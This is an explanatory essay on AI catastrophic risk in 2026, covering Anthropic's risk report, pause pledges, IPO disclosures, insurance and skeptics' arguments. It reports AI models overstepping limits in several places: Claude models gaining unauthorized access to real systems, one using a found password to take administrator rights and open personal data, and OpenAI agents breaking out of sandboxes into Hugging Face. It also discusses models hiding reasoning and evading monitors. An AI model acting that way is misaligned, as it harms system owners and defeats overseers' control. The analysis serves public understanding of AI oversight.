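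The claims in the report use phrases such as "very unlikely" in place of numbers, but invented numbers show how the method works:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Share not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | $1 billion | 10% | $0.1 billion |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | $1 trillion | 50% | $5 billion |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | $100 billion | 10% | $1 billion |

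Anthropic first claims that its models probably cannot do much in secret. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing down the steps, at keeping their plans out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. The company should therefore be able to see signs of any plotting.

The company considers it very unlikely that its models have pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected. It cites its experience with earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It expects monitoring, restricted computer environments, and reviews of AI-written code to prevent most of the harm from any misalignment it has missed.

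Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were wrong. A model that could hide its reasoning might pass the alignment tests and also get past the monitoring. In the invented example, if this raised the probability of pervasive misalignment from 1% to 5% and the share of harm not prevented from 50% to 90%, the expected harm from such misalignment would rise from $5 billion to $45 billion.

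In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025, and the company's February 2026 report also rated it very low. According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims in August still pointed to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The system card gives recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason.

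In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for a test, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, because it found these three incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He reports that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. If each incident happened in a single run, that is about one in every 47,000 runs. A test of 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 2% chance of catching one. Anthropic can therefore report accurately what a model did in its tests and still miss rare behavior that appears when millions of people use it.

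Mowshowitz also objects to the list of eight routes. He thinks the incidents at OpenAI mostly involved harm that agents caused incidentally while pursuing some other goal, and Anthropic's threat model leaves out this kind of harm. Ruling out eight particular plans is weak evidence against something nobody thought of. He still praises the company for publishing alarming information it could have kept private.

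METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. Its review of the misalignment section was fairly light. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. They state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

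METR had much more access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the website rud.is, says the company's best tests of research tasks were no longer much help because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

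Even a perfect report on Anthropic's models would cover only part of the industry's risk of causing a catastrophe. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 4.9%, and a report from one company would cover only its own 1%. Anthropic also limits its misalignment assessment to present models, while Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% presumably includes future systems from every developer, which nobody can test yet.

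### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, according to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute.

In February 2026 Anthropic divided its commitments into two columns, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). One lists what the company unilaterally refuses to do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not promise to avoid unilaterally. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center for AI Safety says that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause by making this change.

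The change fits Amodei's view that stopping alone would let others take the lead. A company that paused alone would avoid the danger posed by its own next model, but a competitor might soon release one that was just as dangerous and less carefully tested.

However, a pledge matters most when it is hard to keep. If every company will pause only when all the others do, none will pause until they all agree to. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had broken the pledge.

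Companies can also revise the thresholds. Anthropic changed its definitions for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before the August report. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed one. He accepts that evidence can justify looser rules, but thinks companies should be much slower to change their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

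OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, and by August 28 it was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Resignations, letters and replies

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and the total later passed 1,300. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta signed, as did Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

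The signers wanted the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown, so OpenAI could endorse the letter without changing its plans. In its reply, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company agreed that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Coxon did not think the companies could wait. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work could not withstand the pressure on the companies, but did not call it fake.

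City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This reply does not settle Coxon's complaint, because even the best safeguards in the industry may be inadequate. Hubinger wrote that the company was "trying its best", but agreed with Coxon about the danger.

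By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff at all the leading developers to leave if they prioritized safety, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A month earlier, Christiano had instead joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks. Staff who leave stop contributing to the race but lose the chance to influence decisions from inside.

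Amodei's proposal to slow down drew objections too. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it. They say its rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because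 it presents itself as the safe choice.

The signers include the safety researchers Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The signers do not share an estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could have signed because of the warning about concentrated power. Many are mathematicians, philosophers or authors with no special knowledge of Anthropic's safety work.

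Some of the charges have more support than others. Anthropic did give up unilateral commitments in February. On lobbying, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. He did not think it was clearly better than no bill.

The charge of racing is harder to judge. In the essay published twelve days after the statement, Amodei denied that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and he proposed legal limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

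The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks these limits would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei hopes to make good use of an extra year or two, but if alignment takes much longer, his plan would end with companies building systems they still could not control.

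## What companies tell investors and insurers

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned potential shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appears in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's leaders had said much the same in interviews, often more bluntly. But investors who lose money can sue over what a prospectus contains or omits, so the company's lawyers had reason to include the warning whether or not its directors believed it.

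### Why a prospectus differs from an interview

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact or leaves out a fact investors needed. They don't have to show the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show they checked the document with reasonable care.

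A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, a test close to expected harm. Directors may therefore have to disclose the risk of a disaster they consider very unlikely.

Risk factors are meant to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect the company against lawsuits, according to *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026), a post on a securities-law blog. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages companies from listing risks that apply to any business. But omitting a warning can be very expensive, and companies are rarely sued over an unnecessary one.

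This system is poorly suited to the risk of human extinction. Ervine asked who would be left to sue, and even investors who won could recover no more than they had paid for their shares. In earlier filings, she found companies that treated AI's effects on society mainly as a threat to their own reputations. She still thought it would be strange for AI companies to promise a better world without mentioning that AI might end it, since their chief executives had publicly speculated about this.

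### What Anthropic disclosed

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's sentence on existential risk in full. The sentence begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and applies to "sufficiently advanced AI systems" without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence gives no probability, date or death toll.

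Anthropic also wrote that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and may be outdated, and that they had not always worked. The two passages together make a stronger warning than either does alone, because the earlier one could be about AI that someone else built carelessly.

Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan reports that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic's August risk report had rated the danger from misalignment low, largely because the models seemed unable to do much in secret. If that evidence weakens, the company will have less reason for confidence even if the models behave as well as before.

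Anthropic relies on its models for a growing share of its code and research, including safety research, so a flaw in one model could spread to its successors. The blogger Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes the company's admission that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". Carpenter mocks the filing for its euphemisms. For instance, after warning about spreading flaws, Anthropic added that its ability to release useful models "could be adversely affected".

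Some disclosures describe past events, such as the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models gained access to real systems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company had a legal reason to be specific, because courts have found it misleading to warn that something "could" happen when it already has.

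Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its IPO filing to the SEC in June, and Reuters reviewed a version of the prospectus in September. In it, Anthropic called the returns on safety work unclear and did not disclose the cost of that work, according to the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). The company had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

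### How it compares with other filings

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its offering document to risk factors, compared with about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's September version. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of its business. Reuters knew of few companies, if any, that had suggested their products might cause human extinction, and Mills calls Anthropic the first in modern history to do so. OpenAI's lawyers were still working on its offering documents in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

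Anthropic's risk factors are unusual in their content, but the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous a company is. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but also 50,400 in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that few people see as a threat to civilization. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks.

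### Sincere belief or legal protection

The warning is consistent with what Anthropic's leaders and researchers have said for years, which suggests they mean it. But those earlier statements also made the warning hard to leave out. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, had already published his estimate of the chance of extinction. If the prospectus had left out extinction, an investor who later lost money could have asked why. Even directors who thought Hubinger was completely wrong would still have had good reason to approve the warning.

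Directors would probably have published much the same warning whether or not they were worried. Suppose a company that fears extinction would include such a warning 99% of the time, and an unworried company with equally outspoken staff would include it 90% of the time. An investor who thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic's directors were worried should raise that only to about 52% after reading the warning. The warning is even weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, since directors who put that probability at one in 10,000 could sign the same sentence as directors who put it at one in four.

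In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic understated the danger from AI in its S-1, the SEC form for a registration statement. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and describes misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. In his reading, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

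Before the filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that if Anthropic used its researchers' language, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a signed admission, and if it used milder language, its own staff would contradict it. The article predicted that the company would describe extinction as regulatory, reputational and legal risk. Anthropic did use the word "existential", but it kept the conditions and left out Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

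Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the company for including little in the filing about the risks to people who aren't investors. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Securities law doesn't require one, because it protects people who buy shares.

The prospectus also bears on the charge that AI companies warn of doom to advertise how powerful their products are. Anthropic gave investors the same warning it had given the public, in a document that exposes it to lawsuits. The warning could also hurt the company later, because a person injured by one of its models could use it to argue that the harm was foreseeable. But companies face far greater legal penalties for understating their risks than for overstating them, so the filing doesn't rule out exaggeration. Anthropic also used the filing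 to promote AI, telling investors that it would change the economy more than electricity did. The warning may help sell shares by supporting that claim, but it could still be true, since a product that powerful might well be dangerous.

Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares at $83 each despite the warning in its prospectus, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This is weak evidence that they think extinction unlikely, because fear of extinction has little effect on a share price. An investor who expects a disaster to bankrupt Anthropic alone should sell its shares and buy something else, but there is nothing safer to buy if the disaster would kill everyone.

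### Why insurers refuse some risks

Anthropic also wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". US property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay in claims, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and car accidents as well.

Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

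Insurers can cover large numbers of accidents cheaply if the accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, totaling about $100 million. In about 19 years out of 20, it will get between 80 and 120 claims, so it needs only a modest reserve and can charge each client a little over $10,000 a year.

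Now suppose all 10,000 clients use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance a year of a flaw that costs each of them $1 million at once. Each client's risk is the same as before, and so is the insurer's average loss. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. If its investors want an 8% return for keeping $10 billion available, that adds $800 million a year to the cost. Each client would then have to pay about $90,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. Few would buy the policy, and the insurer might not offer it.

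Uncertainty about the probability has a similar effect. If one analyst puts the annual chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, the expected annual loss is $100,000 by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. An insurer that charges a price in between may attract mainly the companies that know they are riskier than average.

A refusal to insure is poor evidence that a disaster is likely. Life insurers cover death, which is certain, because they can predict roughly how many clients will die each year. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge. Many excluded it after the attacks, although they did not expect terrorists to destroy most of the buildings they insured. Insurers do sometimes refuse coverage because a disaster has become more likely. Some have stopped selling home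 insurance in parts of California because the risk of wildfire there has risen.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

Many older insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" coverage and worry that they have accepted AI risks without charging for them. The cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called Anthropic's IPO warning about catastrophic AI risk "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

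Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One version removes coverage for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, while another removes it only for claims such as defamation. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions would apply to a single false sentence from a chatbot as well as to a disaster, so they are not assessments of catastrophic risk.

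Other insurers sell coverage made for AI. Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for losses caused by AI tools that work worse than expected. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Insurers can test for that kind of failure before they set a price, and they limit what they will pay. But a limit on each policy does not prevent a large total loss when the same flaw affects many clients. In the example above, each client effectively had a limit of $1 million, and the insurer still owed $10 billion.

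### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. American insurers together offered $60 million in liability coverage per reactor. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage, more than 100 times the available coverage. Yet experts consulted for the study put the chance of a major accident between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year per large reactor. Even at the highest probability, the expected property damage was only $70,000 a year per reactor.

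Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. The government promised up to $500 million on top of private insurance, and total liability was capped at $560 million. Later amendments moved most of the cost to the industry. Operators now carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all U.S. reactor owners must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that.

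Every nuclear plant owner pays for a serious accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. AI developers could set up a similar fund, much like the shared liability proposed in Lawfare. If five companies each promised $20 billion, they could cover a $100 billion disaster but only a tenth of a $1 trillion one. Capping each company's share would also weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which is the problem Weil sees in existing tort law.

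Deciding which losses the fund should cover would be harder. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known operator, but an AI disaster might involve a model that its developer released openly, another company modified and a criminal used. The developers paying into the fund might then dispute whether any of them had caused it.

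## Lawyers, engineers and executives who think catastrophe is the wrong focus

Some experts think that companies, insurers and lawmakers who prepare for an AI catastrophe are concentrating on the wrong problem. They make four main claims:

- the disaster scenarios are implausible;
- attention to extinction crowds out the harms AI already does;
- the warnings serve the interests of AI companies;
- laws built around risk work badly even when the risk is real.

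These claims are separate, though people often treat them as one. A warning can be both profitable and correct, and a law against a real danger can still be a bad law. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts only some of the claims. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, but he thinks at least some people at AI companies sincerely fear it.

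### Are the disaster scenarios plausible?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He was equally calm about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks the agents did what OpenAI had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

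LeCun said in Seoul on October 12 that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. Outside mathematics and software, he said, it only reproduces what people already know. He does not expect a superhuman system to appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually and in several fields at once. He also thinks AI needs a new design before it can understand the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, is working on such a design, so he has a commercial interest in the view that current models are limited.

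LeCun's two exceptions, software and mathematics, are large. An AI that is good at software can attack computer systems or help build its successor. In mathematics, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems, the month after LeCun spoke. His point about the physical world applies more to extinction than to cyberattacks because, as the RAND study found, an AI that killed everyone would have to keep its own power stations running.

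Milton Mueller, who teaches at Georgia Tech and has studied information technology policy for four decades, told the university that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". That objection applies equally to LeCun and the people he criticizes. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Mueller reviews the literature and traces the fear of AGI to three mistakes: believing that a machine can have general intelligence, that it will have its own goals and survival instinct, and that superior calculation will give it power over physical resources and institutions.

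Mueller's first point is partly about terminology, and some of the security practitioners IST surveyed also rejected the term AGI. But a model that can find flaws in a bank's software is dangerous whether or not anyone calls its intelligence general. As for the second point, an AI agent could resist interference without having desires, just as a chess program defends its queen because that helps it win. The third point is harder to answer, because the most detailed extinction scenarios do require an AI to gain control of laboratories, factories or weapons.

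Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He blames the July incident on bad engineering and says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

LeCun and Jordan are probably right that better engineering would have prevented the incident. Whether that is reassuring depends on what *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the Argument from Human Frailty. This argument holds that AI threatens human survival only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious, and that society should reduce those failings anyway, so it has little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study takeovers to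 learn which failings matter most. If every possible disaster counts as human error, the claim is also true of any technology and doesn't show how likely people are to avoid the error. OpenAI did not build a secure sandbox, although it had the money and staff to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the claim that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises people not to build one. Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. He later came to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated.

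Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before a superintelligence exists, but doubt that people could do so afterward, because it could earn money, manipulate public opinion and find other ways to get resources. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that surpasses people at almost everything will also surpass them at avoiding shutdown, but the definition doesn't show that anyone can build one.

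Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, applies similar doubts to the best-known book on the other side, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers grow AI models through training without understanding the result, so a superintelligence would probably end up with strange goals and no use for people. Kraus thinks they leave three questions open:

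- **How hard is alignment?** Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that does nothing for their survival. But nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop training, test a model and change it.
- **Would a misaligned AI win?** It would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents, some of which could monitor it.
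- **What would happen first?** In the book's story, a model called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developer does no serious safety testing and no government has meaningful AI rules. Kraus finds this unrealistic, because smaller disasters would probably alarm people earlier.

The third answer has held up fairly well. By the time AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, several states had passed laws on frontier models and developers were testing for sabotage, though the tests missed some incidents. But Kraus thinks it is too early for the skeptics to "declare victory", and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

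### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, the most influential alternative to the extinction scenarios, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, and reject the idea that it is like a separate species. They argue that businesses and governments take years to adopt a new technology, which gives people time to adjust, and that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

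Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of this view after the incidents of summer 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, before a model's release, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at cyberattacks, because they gave too little weight to its "jaggedness", the fact that it can be far better at one task than at another. They now say that agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and that governments should act urgently.

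They still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for people to notice and respond. As evidence, they point out that the misbehaving agents became public knowledge while still far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at hiding what they did. But this evidence includes only the incidents people have found. If agents had hidden five other break-ins, they would look clumsier than they were.

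Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with many safety researchers about the remedy. They would prioritize control over alignment when spending additional money. Alignment tries to make an agent behave well, and control limits what the agent can do even if it misbehaves. They say known control methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but they expect more capable agents to require better methods.

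A response called *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The writer Derek Thompson says the main difference is self-improvement. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

Narayanan, one of the best-known skeptics, does not think AI is close to that kind of runaway improvement. He notes that many software companies now have AI write almost all of their code, but they still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects research to go the same way, with people doing the tasks that are hard to specify. He regards this human bottleneck as a safeguard, and he thinks AI that improves itself in a fully closed loop could remove it. He thinks lawmakers should regulate that process, which also worries Amodei and Pachocki, rather than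 set thresholds for computing power or harm.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made an early version of this argument in a widely read 2023 Undark article responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Money and attention are finite, he wrote, as the statement's use of the word "priority" implied. He argued that focusing on a speculative danger takes time away from addressing biased systems, surveillance, lost jobs and AI's growing energy use.

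Calo considered the risk of extinction low. He saw "no obvious path" from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. Three years later, OpenAI's agents got around some efforts to contain them, without needing hostile intent. He also predicted that work on extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. There have been many of these, but California, New York and Illinois have also passed binding laws on catastrophic risk. Calo has continued to work on present harms, and in July 2024 he testified to a Senate committee about how AI worsens threats to privacy.

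Others still argue that catastrophe is the wrong focus. Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI policy in September, and that this seems to happen at least once a year. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI skews debates about how AI already affects people.

The evidence that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out attention to AI's present harms is weak. Swoboda and colleagues found that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud as well as larger dangers. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had stayed level or grown, measured by Google searches and funding for organizations in the field.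 Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

These trends cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) came closer in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, an experiment that showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. However, the study measured the opinions of ordinary readers, not legislators, who may have to choose which bill gets a hearing.

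Both sides may also be describing the same change differently. Suppose a legislature used to hold 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a public scare it holds 30, including 15 about present harms. Present harms now get half of the hearings instead of all of them, but five more hearings than before.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Calo suggested that AI companies could gain from talk of extinction because discussing a distant threat costs them less than correcting the harms their products do now, and because it makes those products sound important. He called doomsaying "great marketing", whereas LeCun calls the same warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two may have different audiences in mind, since a claim that frightens voters could still impress investors.

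Kayser-Bril (2026) develops Calo's first point in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. In December 1953, American cigarette executives decided to respond to evidence of smoking's harms by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by drawing attention to possible future harms, and that this makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can handle their own creations.

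He notes that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not observe it. At the time, European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, which included rules on discrimination and other documented harms. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

Part of this history is doubtful. Kayser-Bril says that government documents from a few years earlier, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left humans extinct, although it advised that such fears should have little effect on policy. If companies hoped to escape the AI Act by talking about future dangers, they partly failed, because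 the final law added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

Comparing AI with other industries can also support the opposite conclusion. Kayser-Bril points out that even nuclear companies always played down the chance or the size of an accident. AI executives who warn of catastrophe may be using a new tactic, or they may believe what they say. Swoboda and colleagues consider the tactic risky because frightened voters are likely to demand more regulation.

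Marcus accepts that the fear is sincere but thinks it has made the leading companies richer. He writes that investors "toss in billions more" after every warning. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that rise, and that it also explains why more people began to worry.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate interest from belief:

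- **What executives say in private.** Internal documents from tobacco companies, which came out through lawsuits, showed that executives knew more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. If AI executives were inventing a danger, their private messages should sound calmer than their speeches. Coxon reports the reverse at Anthropic and OpenAI, but he is one witness.
- **What the warning costs the speaker.** Jordan says that young employees who resign already have their stock options. Coxon, however, left before his shares had vested.
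- **What the company lobbies for.** A sincere company should support rules that cost it money or slow it down. A company that wanted only publicity would support vague rules, or rules that hurt smaller competitors.
- **Whether people with nothing to sell agree.** Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is a poor test of whether the company believes it, because its lawyers had reason to include it either way. None of this evidence would rule out that people have deceived themselves into believing what suits their employer. The skeptics have interests too. One of the loudest critics of the warnings has been the chief executive of a chipmaker, which would sell fewer chips if AI slowed down.

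### Is risk regulation the wrong tool?

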